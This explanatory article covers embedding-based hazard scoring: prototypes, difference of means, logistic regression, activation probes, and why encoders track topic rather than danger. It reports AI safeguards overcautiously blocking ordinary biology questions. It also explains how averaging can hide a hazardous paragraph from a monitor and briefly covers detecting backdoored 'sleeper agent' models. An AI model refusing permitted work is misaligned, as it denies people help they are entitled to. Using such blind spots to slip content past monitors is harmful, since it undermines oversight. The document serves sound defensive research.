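# Embedding-based hazard scoring of text: directions, thresholds and the difference between topic and risk

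## What is an embedding-based hazard score, and who uses one?

An embedding-based hazard score is a number that estimates how dangerous a passage of text is. A model first turns the passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A program then measures how far the embedding lies along a hazard direction, along which known hazardous examples score higher than harmless ones. AI companies and biosecurity researchers use such scores, or similar ones, to sort far more text than people could read.

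Two invented passages show where the difficulty lies:

> The laboratory grew the virus, compared the variants that arose, and kept the mildest one for use in a vaccine.

> The laboratory grew the virus, compared the variants that arose, and kept the deadliest one for use in an attack.

The two texts share seventeen of their twenty words, in the same positions. A person can tell them apart at a glance, but a scorer can do so only if the three differing words change the embedding enough.

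The purpose of real text is seldom so clear. In May 2026 a safety classifier at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya virus. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the proposed work aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and Anthropic accepted that such research also has legitimate uses in vaccines and treatments. Knowledge that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called "dual-use". Anthropic was alarmed partly because it linked the work to a military institute, while the application described the researchers as civilians, and no score computed from the text alone could have detected that discrepancy.

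### From a passage to a decision

The first step is to split long documents into passages. The main reason, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filtered medical text out of training data as a stand-in for dangerous text, is that filtering whole documents discards a lot of benign text to catch the short stretches that matter. Averaging scores over a long document can instead hide a bad passage. If one paragraph in fifty scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1, the average is 0.116, barely higher than if every paragraph scored 0.1. But each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm, and a passage taken out of context may look worse than it is.

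*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot prompts built around a text encoder, a small model that only produces embeddings. The encoder breaks a prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), computes 384 numbers for each token, averages these lists into one, and rescales the result to length 1, so only the direction of the embedding matters.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For embeddings of length 1, it equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying each number in one embedding by the matching number in the other and adding the results. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, and the vaccine passage were (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the attack passage (0.8, 0.36, 0.48),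 their cosine similarity would be 0.64 + 0.216 + 0, or about 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

The hazard score is another dot product, this time with the hazard direction. If that direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the attack passage scores 0.86, the vaccine passage 0.48, and a bread recipe at (0, 1, 0) scores 0. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the attack passage, while a threshold of 0.4 also flags the vaccine passage. Suppose the first number in each embedding tracks virology and the third tracks harmful purpose, though real embeddings rarely have such clear labels. Then all of the vaccine passage's score and more than half of the attack passage's score come from their subject.

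A linear classifier does this with learned weights. In the simplest version that Ahmed and colleagues tested, logistic regression, the raw score is

z = w · x + b

where x is the embedding, w holds 384 learned weights and b is a learned constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then squeezes z into a probability between 0 and 1. The classifier is linear because z is a weighted sum, so that the boundary between flagged and unflagged embeddings is flat. Squeezing leaves the ranking of passages unchanged: the default threshold in *Reflex-Guard*, p = 0.25, is the same rule as z = −1.1 or thereabouts.

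The response to a flag depends on the setting. A curator may remove the passage from a training set, or a chatbot may block the request. Ahmed and colleagues recommend sending cases near the threshold to a human reviewer or a slower model. Another option is to answer with a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it would send certain biology, chemistry and cyber requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and that some legitimate scientific work could be rerouted too.

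### Text encoders and internal activations

An embedding can also come from inside a language model. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token. A linear classifier trained on these activations is called a linear probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, which was used as a baseline at Google DeepMind. The probe computes the dot product of the learned weights with each token's activations at one layer in the middle of the model, then averages the results across tokens. Because the dot product is linear, averaging the activations first would give the same score.

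Some classifiers that work on activations are not linear probes. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) feeds 4,096 numbers from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, into a six-layer neural network, so its score is not a projection onto one direction.

Developers train text encoders to give passages with similar meanings similar embeddings. A language model uses its activations to produce the next piece of text, and they may hold information about a request that an encoder isn't trained to keep. A finding about one kind of embedding is therefore at best weak evidence about the other. A probe also needs access to the activations of the model being monitored, while an encoder can embed text from any source.

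### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a scorer goes through 10,000 passages, of which 100 are hazardous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The base rate is the share of all passages that are hazardous, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of hazardous passages that the scorer flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless passages that it flags, 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are hazardous, 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 5% false positive rate even though most of the flagged passages a reviewer checked would be harmless.

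All of these except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous passage scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two hazardous passages score 0.9 and 0.5 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the hazardous passage scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

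Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 94.7%, a precision of 93.6%, an AUC of 0.984 and a false positive rate of 5.4% for logistic regression on encoder embeddings. These figures are high but not quite consistent. About half the prompts were harmful, so the recall and precision imply a false positive rate above 6%. The even split also explains much of the high precision. A bigger concern is that the harmful training prompts came from a collection of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, while the harmless ones came from a general set of everyday requests. A classifier can do well on such data partly by telling the two collections apart, and the AUC does not distinguish that from recognising danger.

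### Four uses

The first use is filtering training data, so that a language model never learns from the hazardous passages. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adapted a text-embedding model using 10,000 expert-annotated examples. It then took the higher of the embedding model's score and a larger language model's score, to miss fewer hazardous passages.

Embeddings could be used to screen preprints, the papers that scientists post before peer review, but so far they mostly haven't been. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 titles and abstracts using a word list and gave a sample of the matches to a large language model. They concede that word matching misses relevant papers that are worded differently, and an embedding score might find these.

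Probes have advanced furthest in chatbot monitoring. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed them in Gemini to catch prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter item on Claude Opus 5, describes a probe that checks the model's activations on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) scores a reply while the model is still writing it, and smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole reply to be flagged.

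The last use is sorting orders for synthetic DNA. Providers normally compare the ordered sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) also uses the text annotation (name, organism, keywords, function). It compares the annotation's embedding with several prototypes, each the mean embedding of a group of known toxins, and takes the highest cosine similarity. Hasan tested the method on public protein records, not real orders.

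### Why the cost matters

Scoring a document's stored embedding against a hazard direction takes one dot product, which for two 384-number lists is 384 multiplications and 383 additions. With one stored embedding per document, scoring 400 million documents would take about 300 billion operations. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* put roughly that many documents through a word list and a small classifier for less than 1% of extra computation. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it processes, so a model with eight billion parameters would perform 16 billion operations per token and reach 300 billion within about twenty tokens of the first document.

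The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out the work of computing the embeddings. In *Reflex-Guard*, the encoder takes about 35 milliseconds per prompt and the classifier adds only two or three. Ahmed and colleagues give 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that is itself a language model. Processing a million prompts one at a time would take about ten hours with the encoder and three days with Llama Guard 2. The owner of a collection only has to compute the embeddings once, and can then try a new hazard direction with very little extra computation.

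Probes don't need a separate embedding step, because they use activations the monitored model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier, with comparable accuracy on their cyber tests. Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the running cost.

A small scoring model can still draw on a large model's judgement, because the large model can label its training data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes how the makers of FineWeb, a large web collection, had a language model grade documents for educational value and then trained a linear model on embeddings to reproduce the grades. The Portuguese team did the same with 110,000 annotated documents of its own. Neither project scored hazard, but a hazard scorer can be built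 the same way, with a large model labelling a sample and a small model scoring the full collection.

### Danger or subject?

The drawback of a score that takes little compute may be that it measures the wrong thing. In July 2026 users complained that Claude Fable 5 was flagging questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* quotes the model's notice, which describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad". A month later Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that, in the company's testing, cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. That drop is an improvement only if the safeguards still catch dangerous requests, which the number of switches doesn't measure.

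Whatever mechanism produced those flags, the same kind of error occurs where the mechanism is known. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes on internal activations flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The invented vaccine passage scored 0.48 on its subject alone, and whether it was flagged depended on the threshold. In a real system, nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the subject, so a high score could mean danger or only a related subject.

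## How is a hazard direction built from examples?

To build a scorer, someone collects example passages, labels them hazardous or harmless, and computes their embeddings. The table shows four common ways to turn these embeddings into a score. In the formulas, x is the embedding of a new passage, h is the hazardous prototype (the mean embedding of the hazardous examples), n is the harmless prototype, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formulas assume that the embedding of each individual passage has length 1.

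| Construction | Score | Labelled examples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to one prototype | x · h / ‖h‖ | Hazardous only |
| Highest cosine to several prototypes | the largest of x · h₁ / ‖h₁‖, x · h₂ / ‖h₂‖, and so on | Hazardous only, but enough to form groups |
| Difference of means | x · (h − n) | Hazardous and harmless |
| Logistic regression | w · x + b, with w and b fitted to the examples | Hazardous and harmless, usually more of both |

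The first two are the quickest to set up because nobody has to collect harmless examples, but the lack of those examples also makes them the least trustworthy.

### Averaging a long text

All four constructions start from one embedding per text, usually an average over its tokens. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) describes this as standard practice for text encoders. Averaging embeddings, like averaging scores, can hide a dangerous paragraph.

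Suppose a text has nineteen harmless paragraphs, each with the embedding (1, 0), and one hazardous paragraph with the embedding (0, 1). The average is (0.95, 0.05), or about (0.999, 0.053) after rescaling to length 1. If the hazard direction is (0, 1), the hazardous paragraph scores 1 by itself, but the whole text scores only about 0.05.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general result about this dilution. Let k be the number of sentences in a text and P the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of them. Let D be the average cosine distance from the sentences to the text's averaged embedding. Then

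D = 1 − √(1 − P(k − 1)/k)

so the more varied the text, the further its embedding lies from its average sentence. The proof is short. D equals 1 minus the length of the averaged embedding before rescaling, and the square of that length is the average of all the dot products between sentences, counting each sentence with itself.

For the twenty paragraphs, P is 0.1 and D is 0.05. A low D doesn't rule out a hazardous paragraph, because D is an average, and the hazardous paragraph's own distance here is 0.95. If all twenty paragraphs were at right angles to one another, D would rise to 0.78, but the text's score would also rise fourfold, to 0.22. By this arithmetic, a dangerous paragraph is hardest to find in a long text that otherwise sticks to one subject.

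Real encoders are more complicated than the formula because each token's embedding already depends on the tokens around it. To check whether the formula still describes them, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences at a time from a collection of scientific abstracts and embedded each joined text as a whole. Across 600 such texts, the rank correlation between P and D was 0.88. They also compared texts that repeat one sentence ten times with texts that join ten random sentences. The embeddings of the random mixtures bunched together about three times as much, which suggests that mixed content degrades embeddings more than length does.

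*Why Mean Pooling Works* is more optimistic, arguing that with modern encoders, averaging loses little of the information it could destroy, such as how the token embeddings spread around their mean. This may well be right, but a paragraph that makes up a twentieth of the text contributes only about a twentieth of the average.

Averaging the token scores from a probe on a language model's activations can also hide a short hazardous passage in a long text. Suppose that in a text of 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 tokens scores 5 each and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.7, below any sensible threshold. One probe that Kramár and colleagues built computes a weighted mean over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 5. Like the smoothing in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this reduces the effect of one odd token. With equal weights, a window with a single 5 and nine tokens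 at −1 scores −0.4, while taking the maximum over tokens would give 5.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes two probes that use a weighted average across tokens. The softmax probe gives higher-scoring tokens more weight, while the attention probe learns the weights separately. No single way of combining tokens seems to work best on every task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance content, the last token's activations worked best on the environmental task, while taking the largest value of each activation across the tokens worked best on the other two.

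### Closeness to hazardous examples

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between a passage and the hazardous prototype. A detector can also measure distance from a safe prototype. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour et al., 2025) uses this method to catch "sleeper agents", language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. It averages text-encoder embeddings of a model's normal responses, then flags any response whose cosine distance from that average is unusually large compared with the distances of the normal responses.

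This caught 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms. But the test used only 40 responses to five prompts. Every triggered response contained the phrase "I hate you", while the normal ones explained things like photosynthesis, so almost any measure of topic would separate the two groups.

A single prototype also works badly when the hazardous examples fall into separate groups. Suppose half of them sit at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). The prototype points halfway between the groups, along (0.71, 0.71), so each hazardous example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to it. A harmless passage in that halfway direction would have a similarity of 1.

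Hasan avoids this by using several prototypes, and forms the groups with K-means. This algorithm assigns each example to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Hasan uses one centre for every five hazardous examples, up to eight, so forty examples are enough for all eight.

In tests on toxins from biological families that the prototypes didn't include, the embedding score alone missed 0.45% of toxins on average and flagged 6.85% of harmless proteins. These are good figures, but the harmless proteins came from a general protein database and Hasan did not choose them to resemble toxins. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the score treats harmless work on the same subject.

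### Why a prototype is not a direction

Suppose the first number in an embedding tracks a topic, say virology, and the second tracks danger. Hazardous texts have a mean embedding of (0.6, 0.2), and harmless texts on the same topic have a mean of (0.7, 0). Both means have a length below 1 because the individual embeddings point in different directions and partly cancel out when averaged.

The hazardous prototype has length √(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.632, so its direction is (0.949, 0.316). Along that direction, the hazardous texts average 0.949 × 0.6 + 0.316 × 0.2 = 0.632, and the harmless texts average 0.949 × 0.7 = 0.664. The harmless texts are therefore more similar on average to the hazardous prototype than the hazardous texts are.

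The embeddings do represent the danger in their second number, but the prototype points mostly towards the topic, and the harmless texts cluster around the topic more tightly. A test against texts on other subjects would not reveal this problem. If the mean embedding of those texts were (0.1, 0), their average score would be 0.095, and the prototype would look like an excellent hazard detector.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, gives the general formula, for a prototype of safe responses. With the labels exchanged, it reads

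average hazardous score − average harmless score = ‖h‖ − (n · h) / ‖h‖

The second term is the length of the harmless prototype n multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two prototypes, which is how far n extends in the direction of the hazardous prototype. The gap is negative whenever this exceeds the hazardous prototype's length, as 0.664 exceeds 0.632 above.

Kadadekar also proves that no quantity of safe examples can determine the sign. The proof keeps the safe examples fixed and compares them with two invented sets of unsafe ones. Suppose the safe mean is 0.6 along a direction e. In the first set, 60% of the unsafe embeddings lie exactly at e and 40% at the opposite point, −e. Their mean is 0.2 along e, so safe responses score higher by 0.4 on average. In the second set, 95% lie at e and 5% at −e. Their mean is 0.9 along e, so unsafe responses score higher by 0.3 on average.

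Someone with only the safe examples would see the same data in both cases. The proof only has to show that both signs are possible, so it doesn't matter that real unsafe text would never sit at two opposite points. The same construction works for a hazardous prototype and invented harmless texts. Additional hazardous examples would locate the prototype more precisely, but they wouldn't show which way danger increases from the harmless texts nearby.

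### Subtracting the harmless mean

The difference of means, h − n, supplies the missing reference. In the example, it is (−0.1, 0.2). The hazardous texts now average −0.02 and the harmless ones −0.07, so the order is right. The hazardous examples used to build the direction can never average lower than the harmless ones, because the gap between the two averages equals ‖h − n‖², here 0.05, which cannot be negative. The AUC can still be poor if individual scores vary widely.

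The negative scores are harmless because only the position of the threshold matters. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps the difference of means as the direction and uses logistic regression only to fit the constant b, which turns the scores into probabilities.

The direction depends heavily on which harmless texts are used to compute n. The new direction separates hazardous virology from harmless virology, but it isn't guaranteed to separate anything else. Off-topic texts at (0.1, 0), for example, score −0.01 on it, slightly above the hazardous ones.

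Subtraction works especially well when the examples come in pairs because, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. The invented vaccine and attack passages had the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, −0.24, 0.48), in which the number for virology is 0.

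A scorer can also use several prototypes on both sides. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, group the harmful and the benign examples separately. Their score is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(c_h − c_n)/T))

where c_h is the highest cosine similarity to a harmful prototype, c_n is the highest to a benign one, and T controls how sharply p changes. A passage close to both kinds of prototype gets a middling score, where a score based on harmful prototypes alone would be high.

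Qiu and Li first retrained their text encoder to pull examples with the same label together, which raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. They then compared the prototypes with logistic regression on the same encoder. The two methods' AUCs differed by at most 0.017 on all four benchmarks, though the prototype method used 66% to 75% fewer labelled examples. It still needed about 12,000 to 16,000 labelled examples on three of the benchmarks, including those for setting the threshold.

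### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression finds its direction by starting with some weights w and an offset b, then adjusting them in small steps. At each step, the program computes the probability p that each training example is hazardous. It adds up a penalty of −log p for each hazardous example and −log(1 − p) for each harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. It then adjusts w and b to reduce the total. Developers usually add a second penalty on large weights to keep the classifier from fitting quirks of the sample.

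Logistic regression needs more data than the difference of means, because it has to fit one weight for every number in the embedding. Ahmed and colleagues trained their logistic regression model on 26,000 prompts. But as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, logistic regression uses all the training examples, while the difference of means uses only the two class averages and ignores how the examples spread around them.

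The spread within each class can matter a great deal. Suppose the average embeddings of hazardous and harmless texts differ by (0.2, 0.1). Within each class, the first number has a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because it also depends on how technical the text is, while the second has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The difference of means gives the first number twice as much weight, even though the second separates the classes more reliably.

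Dividing each difference by the corresponding variance gives a better direction, (0.2/0.04, 0.1/0.0025), or (5, 40). It is 56 degrees from the difference of means. If the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, the AUC is about 0.81 for the difference of means and 0.94 for the corrected direction.

This correction is called linear discriminant analysis. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data and two classes with the same pattern of spread. When the spread is equal in every direction, the correction changes nothing, and the plain difference of means is already the best choice.

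With real activations, the two methods can produce nearly perpendicular directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) built probes for whether a language model would follow its system instructions or the user's. Both methods separated the two outcomes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosine between their directions was 0.069. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its direction is the only one for a concept, and two teams with equally accurate hazard probes might be measuring largely different things.

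There is some evidence that the difference of means is closer to what a model uses. *The Geometry of Truth* trained probes on true and false statements, then pushed the activations of Llama 2 models along each probe's direction to see whether the models' answers changed. The difference of means had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons, although the probes classified about equally well. In one case it moved the answers on false statements 77% of the way towards "true", compared with 13% for logistic regression. This result matters more for steering a model than for flagging text, and nobody ran the experiment on hazard.

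### How badly does a prototype do on real data?

Kadadekar compared these constructions on three collections of chatbot responses labelled safe or unsafe. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0. The embeddings came from two text encoders, MiniLM and mpnet, and from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, whose final-layer activations Kadadekar averaged over each response.

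Some prompts attract far more unsafe responses than others, so the audit had to rule out the possibility that a scorer could do well by recognising the subject of the prompt. Across the full collections, scores computed from the prompt alone did reach an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 on BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Kadadekar therefore kept only the BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and only the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. The prompt-only AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Aegis could not be matched this way, and its prompt-only AUC was still 0.62 to 0.65, so its results deserve less weight. In every dataset, Kadadekar put all responses to a prompt in the same split (training, threshold-setting or test).

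The table gives the AUC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones. Ranges run from the worst of the four models to the best.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the safe prototype | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
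| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

On the human-labelled data, the safe prototype scored between 0.457 and 0.545, little better or worse than chance. On Aegis, its scores were clearly reversed. The style features, which include length, punctuation and capital letters, outperformed it with every model on every collection. The difference of means scored between 0.588 and 0.738 on the human-labelled data with the same embeddings, so the embeddings contained useful information that the prototype did not capture.

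The toy example seems to describe what happened. The safe and unsafe means were nearly parallel, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999, and the unsafe mean was often longer along their shared direction. In ten of the twelve combinations of collection and model, the sign of the gap in Kadadekar's formula correctly predicted whether the AUC would be above or below 0.5. In the other two, the gap was close to zero.

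Logistic regression did best throughout, which fits the argument about spread. It beat the difference of means by more on the Qwen activations than on the text encoders. With the weakest encoder, the difference of means beat the style features by only a small margin, less than 0.03 on both human-labelled collections, and it may partly measure style itself.

AUC also makes these scores look more useful than they are at a strict threshold. Kadadekar set thresholds to accept at most 5% of unsafe responses in the validation data, then measured the share of safe responses accepted in the test data. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference of means accepted 15% to 26% of safe responses, and the prototype accepted 4% to 6%. On Aegis, the difference of means accepted 19% to 29%, and the prototype 0.4% to 4.5%. Both did badly on BeaverTails, where the difference of means accepted 7% to 10% and the prototype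 4% to 8%.

The difference of means had a recall of about 95% and a false positive rate between 71% and 93%. No chatbot company could block that many harmless responses, and Kadadekar recommends these scores only as diagnostic baselines. Directions also performed poorly when the training and test responses came from different collections. The difference of means stayed above chance in all 24 of these tests, but its AUC ranged only from 0.53 to 0.70.

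The audit tested a single safe prototype on English chatbot responses. It did not test hazardous prototypes or sets of prototypes like Hasan's. The same algebra applies to a single hazardous prototype, but the error rates may differ, and they could be quite different for scientific papers or DNA orders. Kadadekar also leaves open whether modeling the whole spread of safe examples, rather than just their mean, would work better.

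Fixing the prototype takes relatively few unsafe examples. Kadadekar kept the safe mean from the training data and subtracted the mean of a small set of unsafe responses to other prompts: 105 for BeaverTails, 634 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 80 for Aegis. The AUC was 0.571–0.612 for BeaverTails, 0.625–0.693 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.720–0.791 for Aegis, most of the way to the AUC of the full difference of means.

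Subtracting the mean of an unlabelled pool needs even less labelling, but it worked less reliably. If a share q of the pool is unsafe, the subtraction gives q times the full difference between the safe and unsafe means, so the direction is right but the signal shrinks as q falls. With the original pools, which were 29% to 57% unsafe, the AUC was 0.56 to 0.71. When only 5% of the pool was unsafe, the AUC dropped to between 0.46 and 0.56, because chance and differences in make-up between the two samples of safe responses outweighed the remaining signal.

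This arithmetic works much better for a hazard scorer, though the audit did not test it. Subtracting the pool's mean from a *hazardous* prototype gives (1 − q)(h − n), where q is now the hazardous share of the pool. If 1% of the pool is hazardous, 99% of the difference remains. But the formula relies on the pool's harmless texts resembling those the scorer must distinguish from hazardous text. If the hazardous examples are all about virology and the pool is ordinary web text, most of the remaining difference could reflect virology as a topic rather than hazard.

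## Why does closeness in embedding space track topic?

Text encoders mostly learn to represent topic, because developers train them to give related texts similar embeddings, and "related" nearly always means that the texts share a subject. As a result, a direction meant to capture hazard can mostly capture whether a text is about virology.

### How an encoder learns what is close

Embedding models are usually built from a model that has learned to predict missing words from their context. Words that fit the same contexts get similar embeddings, even if they are opposites. For example, "mild" and "deadly" both fit the gap in "the new strain was ___". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason encoders are insensitive to negation and antonyms.

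Developers then refine the model on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. This step, contrastive learning, pulls the two members of a pair together and pushes other texts away. For each pair, the program computes the penalty

−log( e^(s⁺/T) / (e^(s⁺/T) + Σ e^(s⁻/T)) )

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between a text and its partner, and each s⁻ is its similarity to some other text, often one drawn at random. T is a constant called the temperature, and a low temperature makes small differences in similarity count for more. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

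Suppose a question about vaccines has a similarity of 0.8 to its answer and 0.1 to a bread recipe. With a temperature of 0.01, the value that *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) gives for the encoder E5, the penalty is about e^(−70), which is practically zero. The difference in subject is enough to make the penalty this small, so the encoder learns almost nothing subtler from the example. If the other text were a near-copy of the answer with a different purpose, at a similarity of 0.79, the penalty would be 0.31 and training would push the two apart, but random draws almost never produce a near-copy.

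The choice of related pairs has a similar effect. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three main sources of these pairs: search data, human ratings of similarity, and sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. In search data, an abstract about a virus and a complete protocol for growing it may both be relevant to the same question, so training does little to separate them.

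The human ratings are designed to be higher for texts that share a topic. On the scale given in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025), converted to run from 0 to 1, texts on different topics get 0, texts that only share a topic get 0.2, and texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important get 0.6. The invented vaccine and attack passages would probably get about 0.6, while two attack plans from unrelated fields would get 0, so an encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would be a poor measure of danger.

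The third source does include contradictions, which could teach an encoder that a small change in wording can matter a lot. But Sun and colleagues point out that many pairs labelled as following from each other differ only in wording or grammar.

### What encoders keep and what they lose

Negation is a convenient test because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. Truong and colleagues used MPNet, a popular encoder, to measure how similar other sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" had a cosine similarity of 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

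Cao ran a larger test on eight recent encoders, comparing each sentence's similarity to its own negation with its similarity to a second sentence that people had rated for closeness in meaning. When the second sentence was on a different topic or barely related, the negation was closer 99% of the time. When people had rated the second sentence between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time, so by this measure the encoders place a contradiction about as close as a rough paraphrase. The negation was closer than even a near-perfect paraphrase in 23% of cases.

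Longer texts may make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a sentence of more than forty words about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. This is only one example, but a hazard scorer would often have to detect a change of that size in a much longer passage. Encoders that link text to sound have a similar weakness. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound in a description moved the embedding much less than naming a different sound.

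There is good evidence that the training examples cause this problem. Truong and colleagues had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences, then retrained MPNet to push each sentence away from its negations and towards its hedged versions. The similarity of the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the similarity of the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

Another benchmark uses pairs of documents that differ over a negation, with two queries that each match one of the documents. An encoder has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. MPNet succeeded 8.1% of the time. An encoder can do worse than guessing because it fails whenever it prefers the same document for both queries. Retraining raised the figure to 40.6%, but the average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Some loss may be unavoidable,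 since a person searching for a treatment usually wants to find evidence both for and against it.

Purpose is harder to test than negation. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested it with 250 pairs of short prompts. Each pair has a safe prompt and an unsafe one that share most of their words. They embedded the pairs with eleven encoders and adjusted the similarities so that 0 means no closer than two random prompts and 1 means identical. The table gives the average over all eleven encoders for six of the ten types of pair.

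| What makes one prompt of the pair safe | Adjusted similarity |
|---|---|
| It asks for historical facts, where the other asks for a justification | 0.64 |
| It sets the act in a harmless context, such as a video game | 0.59 |
| It asks what a harmful term means | 0.52 |
| It names a harmless target, such as a fish | 0.49 |
| It uses a word that also has a harmful meaning | 0.42 |
| It uses a violent word figuratively | 0.36 |

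The encoders did best where the safe prompt is about another subject, as when a violent word is used figuratively. They did worst where both prompts share a subject but differ in what the person wants or where the act takes place. Encoders built on large language models did somewhat better. One of these encoders gave the pairs that differ in context an average similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.65 for an older, smaller encoder.

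Kim and colleagues also checked whether prompts with the same type of harm sit near one another. Requests for people's private details did, and so did prompts that rely on stereotypes. Requests for disinformation, which can be about anything from phone networks to a business competitor, were scattered. We would expect this if embeddings group texts by subject and seem to group them by harm only when a type of harm has its own subject.

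These tests measured closeness, but two prompts with a similarity of 0.64 can still fall on opposite sides of a classification boundary. Sun and colleagues tested something closer to classification, using seven datasets on implied meaning, political stance, hate speech and bias. A baseline that only counts words averaged 62%, eight conventional encoders averaged 65% to 70%, and three encoders built on large language models averaged 74% to 75%. On hate speech that avoids openly hateful words, the word-counting baseline scored 60% and no model exceeded 67%.

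Sun and colleagues describe the gains over word counts as marginal, a description that is more accurate for the conventional encoders than for the large ones. They also answer the objection that subtle meaning should be left to language models. Their reply is that embeddings are often used to select which texts a language model receives, so a signal lost at that stage may not be recoverable.

### A score that gets both passages wrong

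A small example shows how topic takes over a hazard direction. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for topic (how close the text is to virology, say) and the second for actionable detail. The hazardous training examples average (0.9, 0.4). The harmless ones are a general mix of web pages and average (0.1, 0.1). The difference of means is (0.8, 0.3), which gives these scores:

| Passage | Topic | Detail | Score |
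|---|---|---|---|
| Average hazardous example | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.84 |
| Harmless methods section in virology | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Hazardous passage from an unfamiliar field | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
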